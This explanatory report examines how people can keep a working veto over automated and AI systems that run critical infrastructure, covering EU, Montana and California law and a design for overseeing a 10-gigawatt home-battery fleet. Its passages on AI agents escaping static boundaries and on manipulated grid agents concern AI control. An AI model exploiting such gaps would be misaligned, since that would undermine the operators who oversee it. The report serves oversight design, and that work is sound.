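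The master therefore keeps the formal veto, but may exercise it from an office ashore. A master there cannot feel the ship move or look out from the bridge, and needs a working data link to change course. If the link fails, the ship has to follow a response that engineers prepared in advance, such as holding its position. The draft code calls the resulting condition a *fallback state*. Holding position may be safe in open water but dangerous near rocks, so whoever designs the response makes part of the decision that a master on board would have made. If one person ashore were responsible for several ships in the same storm, they would also be less able to review each decision.

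### Driverless taxis in a power cut

When it is unclear whether a car can proceed safely, the usual safe response is to stop. This worked badly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stood still in junctions with hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day. The stoppage directly involved AI, since Waymo's driving software relies on machine learning, but the power cut had an ordinary cause.

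The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that the car should proceed. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests had created a backlog and slow answers had in some cases added to the congestion. It did not say how many requests there were or how long cars waited, so its account does not show how many of the stalled cars were waiting for an answer.

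Each request made sense for a single car. In a hypothetical case where an employee takes 30 seconds to answer, one waiting taxi is a brief nuisance, but if 200 cars send requests to 20 employees at once, the last cars wait five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Any large power cut produces the same pattern because many cars request confirmation at the same time. Waymo had planned its confirmation procedure when its fleet was smaller.

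Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Cars that request help less often create shorter queues, but people also have fewer chances to stop a car that misjudges a junction. That is probably a fair trade at a junction most drivers manage alone. Where there is room, having cars pull over before requesting help would keep the human check and make the wait less harmful.

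People outside the company had no comparable way to stop the whole fleet. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. The company agreed, but the city depended on the company's consent during an emergency.

### Declining an assignment

Software in warehouses and delivery companies assigns tasks to people rather than steering vehicles. One refusal seldom stops the service, because the software can give the task to someone else. Fallback capacity for a single declined task is therefore close to 100 per cent, and the business loses little. Whether refusal is bearable depends largely on what happens to the worker afterwards.

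Some refusals have almost no consequences. In warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm selected the box for each order and how to pack it. Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by taking a larger box. This was easy because the larger boxes were within reach. Sometimes workers had information about the items that the algorithm lacked, and sometimes the packing plan was too hard to follow. Larger boxes cost more, so many of these departures were false stops from the company's point of view.

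Refusing to work at the assigned pace is much riskier. Documents from an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, which The Verge published in 2019, recorded about 300 dismissals for low productivity in roughly a year. The tracking system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though Amazon said that supervisors could override them. The documents described automated tracking against set targets and did not attribute the dismissals to AI. Such a system may record a worker as slow for avoiding a badly stacked shelf that looks dangerous. The local manager can correct this only by learning the reason and intervening before the warning counts against the worker, and a manager with targets of their own has some reason not to intervene.

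Managers may also need to work without the software. In November 2024 a ransomware attack disabled services from Blue Yonder, a supplier of scheduling and warehouse software. Starbucks managers in North America had to track employees' hours by hand, and the British supermarket chain Morrisons switched to a backup process for its fresh food warehouses. Both companies kept trading, but neither chose when to stop using the software. A branch manager who merely disliked the software's schedule could hardly have imposed the same extra work on everyone.

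In delivery work, refusing a job can reduce a person's chances of getting the next one. Deliveroo's booking system in Italy gave riders with better records earlier access to the weekly list of shifts. Riders were free to decline shifts, but those who missed a shift they had booked, or cancelled it too late, fell in the ranking and could find the best shifts gone the following week. The system made no allowance for illness or strikes, and a court in Bologna ruled in December 2020 that this was discriminatory. Deliveroo said it no longer used the system.

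## Laws that require a human to be able to stop the system

Rules on refusing a grid order, halting a trade or commanding a ship each cover one industry and apply whether or not AI is involved. Lawmakers have more recently begun to write rules for AI itself, some of which require that a person be able to override the system or switch it off. These rules differ in who has that power, what that person must be able to stop, whether anyone must test that they can stop it, and whether the requirements become stricter when one command affects many assets.

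### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The infrastructure entry in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not include stock trading, payments, air traffic control or shipping. The Act does not cover conventional software, so it would not have applied to the simulation behind the New Orleans order, the voltage relays in Spain or Knight Capital's order router.

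The term "safety component" narrows the entry further. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from the Commission's draft guidelines. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, and so is an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network. Software that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk, nor is a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance.

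The duties would not apply to most tools that advise grid operators. The Commission excludes demand forecasts and software that warns a control centre of a coming outage. It argues that a false warning does not cause an outage, because the operator decides how to respond. The power cut in New Orleans suggests that a false warning can cause one, because staff there disconnected customers based on a prediction they could not check. MISO's software was not AI, but a false prediction from an AI tool could have the same result.

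The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes. It accepts that a faulty forecast could disrupt supply by affecting the grid's stability, but finds no direct link between the tool and that harm.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on matters such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool merely "enriches" the decision. One tool could fit both descriptions. The Commission counts software that detects heavy objects on a weak bridge as a safety component partly because people can manage the bridge without it, as with an emergency button. Yet it excludes the traffic analysis software partly because traffic systems can function without it. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could probably find an excluded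 example that resembles its product.

The guidelines may still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and planned a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The final version will not be legally binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines.

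The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, postponed them. The duties will now apply to the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028.

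### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The amended wording in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the *provider*, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to design and supply it so that people can effectively oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

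The overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Instead of building every safeguard into the product, the provider can specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system without undue delay and inform the provider and the national authority. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help an investigator find out whether anyone overrode the system. Otherwise the deployer is free to organise its own staff.

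Together the two articles address three of the five conditions of a practical veto: information, authority and technical means. Neither sets a minimum time that an overseer must have, so operators have no figure to use when planning staffing. A court could still find that oversight which always comes too late is not "effective".

An acceptable alternative is also missing, because the safe state applies to the AI system, not to the service it runs. Software that controls a city's traffic lights might halt safely by making them all flash amber, but traffic could still come to a standstill. An engineer who expects that will hesitate to press the stop button.

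The Act does not require a person to approve each action. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that it permits fully automated operation as long as people can oversee the system. An engineer who monitors the system and can intervene may therefore be enough.

Neither article requires the deployer to practise stopping the system. Other parts of the Act require providers to test their products before selling them, but for infrastructure the provider generally assesses its own compliance. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a voluntary technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, that covers handing control to a person and verifying that the system remains controllable.

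Article 14 contains one distributed veto, which applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. EU lawmakers chose not to apply the two-person rule to electricity or water. A plausible reason is that a failing transformer, unlike many face matches, cannot wait for a second opinion. That reason does not cover slower decisions, such as whether to install a software update on every device at once.

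### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

Two US states have considered similar duties for infrastructure. Montana's was part of a bill meant mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The operator also needed a risk policy that included a fallback for keeping the facility running without the AI, and had to test the policy and review it every year.

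This version addressed the need for a bearable alternative to the AI, which the EU Act leaves out, and it required testing. However, it did not define a reasonable time or say who would decide to switch the AI off. Even so, an operator could hardly have complied without preparing for the AI to be switched off.

Legislators removed the entire shutdown duty from the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) before enacting it. The Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator develops "after deploying the system". The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. Montana law therefore does not require a way to return control to humans. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* also describes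 this removal as a softening of the bill.

The NIST framework recommends a mechanism for deactivating AI systems that don't work as intended. An operator who follows it carefully may have an off switch, but the law requires only that the policy "considers" the framework.

The enacted duty also covers less software. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", and the Act does not define that term. It excludes systems that perform preparatory tasks or detect deviations from a pattern, and these exclusions could cover many control room tools.

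Another amendment could make it harder to bring the shutdown duty back. Under the Act, state and local restrictions on computing that infringe rights to property or expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as one such interest. The enacted text lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it would have to establish that shutdown is a compelling interest, which the original bill had already specified.

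### California's two attempts

The first version of California's Senate Bill 833 declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The next version allowed AI to propose an action if a person approved it before execution. Later amendments let an agency skip that approval if getting it would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, and review the AI's actions periodically instead.

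By then an action could take effect before anyone reviewed it. The bill still required a human to monitor the system in real time, but it did not require that person to be able to stop it. Requiring human approval would disrupt almost any system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, so the fastest systems would have been the most likely to qualify for the exception.

California's SB 833 would have applied only to state agencies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 833* (2025). It would have covered an agency that runs dams, for instance, but not a privately owned electricity company. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee as oversight personnel to run the oversight arrangements, decide whether prior approval was too disruptive, and assess the agency's compliance every year. A summary of the assessment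 would have gone to the state's Department of Technology, but the public would have had no right to see it.

The California Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to none in June 2025, and an Assembly committee approved it by 15 to none in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). Industry opponents had mainly objected to a duty to report incidents, which the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to drop. The bill still stalled in the Assembly, and a committee held it back again on 13 August 2026.

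McNerney had meanwhile introduced a second bill on AI in infrastructure (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Senate Bill 1011 covered electricity and gas utilities, including private ones. According to CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026), the original version required a structured process through which qualified staff could change or override a system's output. Utilities would have had to run high-risk systems in a staging mode before full use. If such a system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers, the utility would have had 24 hours to report it and 30 days to explain the cause.

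A later draft came closer than any of the other measures to describing a practical veto, and left out only a fallback. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), staff who review an AI model's output must have relevant expertise and enough information, time and data to evaluate it. They must be free to reject, modify or defer the output without suffering for it, and no workflow, performance target or operational pressure may make rejection "functionally impractical".

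The amendments of 18 May 2026 appear to have removed these conditions, judging by the renumbered clauses. The amended bill left the details of human review to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which would have had until January 2028 to adopt standards. Utilities would have needed enough staff for "meaningful" review, as determined by the commission. The commission could also have prohibited a model that threatened safe, affordable or reliable service, which would have given a body outside the utility a veto. On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, before the full Senate had voted on it.

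### Guidance on AI in industrial equipment

No US federal law fills the gap. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published joint advisory principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. The principles cover machine learning, language models and AI agents.

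The agencies advise operators to decide first whether they need AI. They say operators that use it should keep people involved in important decisions, test the models continually, include AI in their plans for handling incidents, and make sure it can fail without disrupting critical operations. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which was Bainbridge's concern in 1983.

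This advice covers testing and fallback better than Articles 14 and 26 do, but it is not legally binding. The agencies also ask operators to examine their dependence on suppliers, but do not propose a limit on how much equipment one supplier's system may control.

### How one overseer can satisfy the rules

| Measure | Who holds the veto | What they must be able to stop | Must anyone test the ability? | Does it address many assets under one command? |
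|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | People the deployer assigns | Any output, and the whole system | Provider tests the product; no drills for overseers | Only by requiring oversight to match the risk |
| Montana, as introduced | The deployer | The AI's control of the facility | Yes, including the fallback | No |
| Montana, as enacted | Nobody named | Nothing named | No | No |
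| California SB 833, not enacted | A person at a state agency | Each action, unless approval is too disruptive | Yearly self-assessment | No |
| California SB 1011 as amended in May 2026, not enacted | Utility staff and the utilities commission | High-risk uses; the commission could ban a model | Left to the commission | No |
| Joint guidance of December 2025, not binding | The operator | Important decisions by the AI | Recommended | No |

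Suppose ten companies each use AI to control 1 gigawatt of home batteries, and regulators treat the software as a safety component. From December 2027, each company would have to assign at least one person to oversee its system. Article 26 uses the plural "natural persons" but sets no minimum, and the requirement for two people in biometric identification implies that one can be enough elsewhere. There would be at least ten overseers, each able to stop a tenth of the capacity.

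Then one company buys the other nine and runs all the batteries from a single system. The law now requires only one overseer on duty instead of ten, and that person must be able to stop 10 gigawatts instead of 1. One person who can stop everything may protect the grid better than ten who can each stop only their own share, but nobody else is there to catch what that person misses.

The households would have no say under either article, because the company operates the AI and is therefore the deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for private purposes. A national authority could order a dangerous system off the market, but it would need time to investigate first. The duties might not apply to the software at all if regulators saw it as a way to optimise electricity use.

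### Should one person be enough?

One argument for a single accountable overseer is that people may fail to act when nobody is clearly in charge. In Ohio in 2003, operators had about an hour to cut power to part of Cleveland, and no one gave the order. Automation adds to this problem. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. If the law makes a company name one person, that person knows the decision is theirs, and investigators can question them about it afterwards.

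A single overseer can also act without waiting for a colleague to agree, and causes fewer false stops than a group in which any member can block an action. Keeping a second person on duty day and night would double the cost of oversight, and a small water company may not be able to afford that. A law that covers both that company and a continental battery operator has to set a minimum that both can meet.

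The overseer works for the company whose system they may have to stop. The company sets their targets, chooses what they see on the screen and decides whether to renew their contract. Article 26 requires the company to give the overseer authority and support, but not independence. Someone who wants a harmful command to go through needs to deceive, bribe or threaten only one person.

Requiring a second independent approval, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, lets fewer harmful actions through than relying on one person, but it also blocks more good ones. That tradeoff isn't worthwhile for a routine adjustment to a pump. It is worthwhile for a command that could black out a region and can wait ten minutes, because knowing whom to blame afterwards doesn't help the people who lost power.

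The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a company can name one person who is accountable for the system while someone outside the company also has the power to stop it, as Senate Bill 1011 proposed for utilities. The argument for a single overseer is strongest when the system is small or an emergency leaves no time to consult, and it weakens as a single command controls more equipment. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", so a regulator could accept one overseer for a town's water pumps and ask for more at a company that controls 10 gigawatts of batteries, although the article does not set a size at which the regulator must do so.

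## How to keep several independent vetoes, and what they cost

This section uses a hypothetical company that runs two million home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, or 10 gigawatts in total, from one control system. Suppose a regulator decides that one overseer is too few for this company. The regulator could add a second overseer, or engineers could limit what a command does, slow it down, or give somebody outside the company a way to stop it. Each of these costs money or slows the system down.

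A single command could shift the grid's balance by 20 GW, twice the fleet's 10 GW rating, if it switched every battery from charging at full power to discharging at full power. That swing is nearly seven times the control reserve of the European grid.

### Limits on what a command can do

Engineers can build a limit into each battery that no remote command can exceed. Suppose a remote command can change a battery's output by at most 2 per cent of its rating per minute. The fleet as a whole can then change by 200 megawatts a minute, and the time before it has changed by 3 GW is

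3 GW ÷ (0.02 per minute × 10 GW) = 15 minutes.

The limit restores the time condition. Staff who need eight minutes to notice, understand and stop a bad command would have seven minutes to spare, and power plants could begin to compensate in the meantime. The company gives up fast trading, because its batteries would need 50 minutes to go from idle to full output. The limit should not apply to a battery's own response to grid frequency, which has to work within seconds.

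If a software update can rewrite the limit, whoever sends the updates can exceed it. Engineers can prevent this by putting the limit in a component that only a technician on site can change, but then a badly chosen limit is expensive to correct. A thousand technicians making ten visits a day each would need 200 working days to reach two million homes.

*A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, raises a different objection, that static boundaries cannot contain such agents. Engineers fix most of a grid's boundaries in advance, for example by separating control networks from office networks, but an agent's reach, tools and chain of delegation take shape while it runs. The objection is convincing for rules about which programs may exchange data, because an agent might combine several permitted steps into something nobody anticipated. But a limit on a battery's output holds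 however the command reached the battery, provided the agent cannot change the limit, so the objection is less convincing there.

A cap on the capacity under one command limits the damage from a mistake that everyone misses. The company could divide its batteries into ten groups of 1 GW, each with its own control system, passwords and update schedule. One command could then cause a swing of at most 2 GW, which is within the reserve. The cap also makes refusal less disruptive, because a supervisor who suspects a fault can switch off one group and keep the other nine running.

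Caps fail when something makes the groups act together, such as shared software or an electricity price that all ten systems respond to. Caps also take away part of what the company gained by merging, since ten systems cost more to maintain than one.

### Second approvals and waiting periods

Requiring several people to approve an action prevents any one of them from authorising it alone, but how much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a separate team checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. The team's technical work, management and budget are all independent, because independence in only one of these would not be enough.

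For the battery company, the second approver could be an engineer at the grid operator who tests the planned action on a separate network model. This would restore both the information needed to judge the action and the authority to refuse it. The check would fail if the engineer saw only the company's summary, or signed because the company had already signed. The grid operator would also have to staff the position day and night.

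A delay before large actions take effect gives people time to use the information they have. The company might have to announce any change above 500 megawatts half an hour before it starts. The rule also has to specify whether the action goes ahead or lapses if nobody replies.

Waiting periods can do harm in an emergency, and they achieve nothing if nobody examines the announcements. A sender can also avoid them by splitting one large command into many small ones, so the rule should add up all changes within the same half hour.

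### Permissions that lapse and stops that work

Most vetoes require somebody to take a conspicuous step. When a permission expires, the company has to ask for renewal, and a person who objects can just not grant it. Tsipursky, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, recommends expiring permissions in an opinion piece, *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*. They would be part of an "authority budget", the most power an AI agent may use before a person has to approve its actions. The piece reports no trial of the idea. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, also advises organisations to define an agent's limits and permissions when they design it.

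Expiry strengthens the authority of the person who grants a permission only if that person reviews each renewal instead of letting it happen automatically. But a forgotten renewal can do more damage than the action the permission was meant to control. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for much of a day. The battery company should therefore stagger its expiry dates, and each battery should fall back to a safe local mode when a permission lapses.

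A separate stop channel gives people back the technical means to refuse automated decisions. It needs its own network, passwords and receiver so that it still works when the main control system is faulty or taken over by an intruder. The grid operator could hold this channel and use it without the company's consent, whereas San Francisco's mayor needed Waymo's consent when he wanted its cars off the road.

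The stop signal must not cause the disturbance it is meant to prevent. If the batteries are supplying 6 GW and all stop at once, the grid loses twice its reserve. A safer signal would make each battery hold its output and then reduce it by 2 per cent of its rating per minute.

A gradual stop also makes the stop channel less useful to an attacker. In December 2024, the security researchers Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette showed that the radio signals used to switch street lamps and some renewable power plants in central Europe had no encryption or authentication. Grid experts doubted that someone could cause a continental blackout this way, but a forged signal could still switch equipment. A company that adds a stop channel therefore has to secure it.

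Staff will find it easier to refuse if they have practised manual operation and seen that the service can continue. Nobody can run two million batteries by hand, so the fallback here is a simple local rule, such as storing surplus solar power for the evening. Staff could practise by running each group of batteries this way for four hours every quarter, which would leave it without central control for 16 hours a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the time.

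Some of the rehearsals should take place during a cold evening peak, when refusing is hardest, because they would reveal little if managers scheduled them all for mild Sunday afternoons. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

### Protecting the person who refuses

A controller who stops a group of batteries because she suspects a problem may be wrong, and may then have to explain the lost revenue to the manager who sets her pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the *andon cord* in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished.

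The cord works partly because a mistaken pull disrupts little work. A pull first calls a team leader, while the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the workstation. The line stops only if the problem hasn't been solved by then, and small stocks of cars between sections let the rest of the factory carry on for a while. If every pull stopped the whole factory for an hour, managers would find it much harder to keep a promise not to punish anyone for pulling the cord.

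The International Labour Organization's Convention 155, a 1981 treaty on safety at work, gives refusal legal protection. Article 13 requires countries to protect workers from "undue consequences" when they leave a work situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. This protection applies even if a reasonable belief turns out to be mistaken. Under Article 19, the employer cannot make them return while the danger continues.

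Most of the refusals discussed here fall outside the treaty. Entergy's operators were in no danger themselves when they cut power to New Orleans, and a controller who walked out would leave the grid unattended. A similar right for control rooms would have to cover danger to the public and let staff withhold a command without leaving their desks.

Such a right should not protect careless or dishonest refusals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge people by how they made a decision, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than by its outcome. They mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. A controller whose employer judges her only by results has a similar reason to obey a doubtful order, because whoever gave it will take most of the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also let only an independent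 supervisor know who challenged a decision, so that junior staff could object safely.

### Named owners, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues aim their wider scheme mainly at companies that build frontier AI, although they want hospitals, banks and utilities to adopt parts of it. Every consequential decision would have a named owner. Before anyone acted, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether people could still undo it. Someone would add the result later. This strengthens authority by making clear whose decision it is, but recording the owner's name doesn't block the decision.

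The supervisor would have that power. An independent team would work inside each laboratory with an employee's access, and a pooled fund, rather than the laboratory, would pay its staff. The team could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. At the battery company, an equivalent list might include merging two groups or sending a software update to all of them.

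A supervisor can fail to use its strong powers. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a supervisor would depend on the laboratory for information and expertise, and that a laboratory might withdraw from a voluntary contract to avoid an expensive stop. They think durable oversight will need legislation.

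Each laboratory would also publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it. Together these times can reveal *review debt*, though neither proves that the system is safe. Review debt builds up when a company moves on before resolving problems in the previous version. If the battery company received a new control model every 30 days and its only test team needed 45 days to check each one, about four of the year's twelve models would still be untested at the end of December. The company would then have to skip versions, hire more testers or run unchecked software.

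The scheme's register of AI agents would be the easiest part for an infrastructure company to adopt. Each agent gets a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. In a 2026 survey for a vendor of control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating that survey as rough. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they also have an interest in its adoption.

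### A framework written for electricity

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which the security specialist Suhail Ahmad Rana published as a preprint in April 2026, is closer to the battery company's business. Its 111 controls cover 11 areas of risk and supplement NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards. Rana argues in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* that no mandatory standard yet covers the integrity of AI models, their gradual loss of accuracy, or the influence of their output on operators. The influence on operators matters most for their ability to refuse a decision, as the Louisiana power cut illustrates for conventional software.

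No utility is publicly known to have tested the framework in operation. Rana offers pilot assessments on his website but names no company that has completed one. A follow-up paper in May compared the controls with NERC's standards. Such a comparison can reveal a gap in the rules but cannot show whether an operator would stop a bad recommendation in time. The claim that AAIGF-E is the first framework of its kind comes from Rana, who also sells advice on AI governance.

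The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, is developing a similar project backed by more companies. EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power in August with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, regulators and technology companies. According to EPRI's *SAFERai*, the project will provide a common way to assess each use of AI by its consequences, autonomy and operating context.

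Utilities face little legal pressure to adopt either framework. As of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Only Arizona had opened a formal examination of the subject.

### The case against more vetoes

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the main objection to distributed control in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, calls a system *tightly coupled* when its steps follow one another with little slack and no chance to wait. A system is *complex* when its parts can interact in ways that designers and operators did not foresee.

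Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. He said complex systems need local discretion because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs these opposite arrangements at once, and he doubted that any organisation could provide them.

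Perrow found that the designers of risky systems usually leaned too far towards central control, but he accepted that immediate central responses had real advantages. Cases from the power industry support both points. In Ohio in 2003, the grid needed somebody who could see the whole region and order a power cut. At Three Mile Island, the instruments misled operators who were following their training. The entire core might have melted if a person who arrived about two hours into the accident had not recognised what they had missed.

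Some people argue for centralisation because of AI. Cornell Policy Review's *Unified by Design* argues that utilities cannot defend the grid against manipulated AI agents without unified oversight and security standards, since one stolen password could set off failures at machine speed. But companies can share a security standard without sharing a control system, so this argument supports common rules more than central control.

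Adding vetoes can also make a system more complex, because each reviewer needs data, messages and a procedure for disagreement, and any of these can fail. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist George Tsebelis identified a slower problem in *Veto Players* (2002). A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy. Suppose the batteries' present limit is 2 per cent a minute, the grid operator wants 1, and the company wants 4. The grid operator will reject any increase and the company will reject any reduction, so they are deadlocked, as they would be at any limit between 1 and 4.

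A third veto player who wanted 3 per cent would change nothing, because 3 per cent lies between what the other two want. One who wanted 0.5 per cent would widen the range of deadlock. Adding veto players therefore makes change harder only when they extend the range of disagreement. Disagreement among independent reviewers helps them block bad commands, but it can also stop them from correcting a bad rule. If new equipment made 2 per cent dangerous, the limit would stay there until the company changed its mind.

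Even when the veto players could all accept any of several changes, they may bargain for months over which one to make. If the company has to repair a security flaw this week, a body whose consent it needs might demand lower electricity prices in return.

Vetoes favour inaction, so they are safe only when inaction is safe. A political veto usually leaves the old law in force, and the country carries on, but refusing to act in a power grid may leave a line overheating.

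### Deciding before the emergency

People can make some refusals in advance, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a "governance latency gap" between how fast a system must act to stay safe and how fast people can judge and authorise its actions. For example, a smart grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. They would hold people accountable for the design and its limits rather than for decisions in real time. In Perrow's terms, people with different knowledge can argue over the limit for months before the equipment applies it instantly.

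Engineers can also reduce coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or extra devices or people doing the same job. They recommend simpler designs with weaker links between parts. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes harm. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, himself proposed splitting systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepted that this would be inefficient.

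The 2 per cent limit and the ten groups of batteries both create the slack a person needs to refuse. But the groups are not fully separate, because they all affect the same grid.

Perrow's objection still largely holds when nobody has foreseen the emergency. Spain's automatic load shedding was set up to respond to low frequency, but the danger was high voltage. A limit chosen in advance also transfers discretion to the people who choose it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. A limit on the batteries could block a fast command that would have saved the grid. Nobody has measured the probabilities, so the case for accepting that risk rests on a judgement that a company able to swing 20 GW can do more damage with one wrong fast command than it is likely to prevent with a right one.

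### A design for 10 gigawatts

The design below sorts the battery company's actions by how fast they take effect and whether anyone can undo them. Idaho National Laboratory's (2026) framework for utilities considering AI also starts from consequences.

| Type of action | Example | Who can refuse | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, easy to undo | A battery responds to grid frequency within seconds | Nobody at the time; the grid operator and the company when they agree the settings | It goes ahead |
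| Fast, hard to undo | All groups switch from charging to discharging within a minute | Nobody needs to; the limit in each battery blocks it | It cannot happen |
| Slow, easy to undo | One group discharges over an hour for the evening peak | The company's shift supervisor or the grid operator, either of whom can halt it | It goes ahead |
| Slow, hard to undo | New software for every battery; a merger of two groups | The company's named owner and an outside reviewer, both of whom must approve | It does not happen |

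Only the last type needs several approvals, because it combines lasting effects with enough time to examine them. After approval, the company would install new software on 20,000 batteries, or 100 megawatts, wait a week and then update one group a week. Updating the whole fleet would take about 11 weeks.

An urgent security repair cannot wait that long. Both reviewers would have to answer within 12 hours, and the company could then update a group every two hours and finish within another day. A reviewer who refused would have to give a technical reason in writing, which would make it harder to delay the repair to win an unrelated concession. If the reviewers still disagreed, the company could move the affected batteries to local mode until they settled it.

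In an emergency, the grid operator could order any group to charge or discharge without a second approval. The company could refuse the order on the same grounds that NERC's rules allow a utility. Each household could switch its own battery to local mode at any time, and a fifth of the charge would always stay available to the home. One household's refusal would barely affect the grid, but being able to refuse would give the owner a real choice about the equipment.

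The company should have to pass several tests before it commands the whole fleet. Inspectors would first send forbidden commands to 300 randomly chosen batteries, using the company's passwords and the manufacturer's update system. If no battery exceeded its limit, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the fleet, or about 100 megawatts, would do so. That result would rule out scattered faults but not a hidden flaw common to every battery, so security specialists would also have to try to break the limit.

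The next test would plant harmful commands in a simulated shift with the normal workload. To pass, staff would have to stop at least nine in ten of them within 15 minutes and refuse no more than 2 per cent of the harmless ones. These pass marks are a starting point for debate. A regulator would set the final ones by weighing the harm from a blackout against the harm from a false stop.

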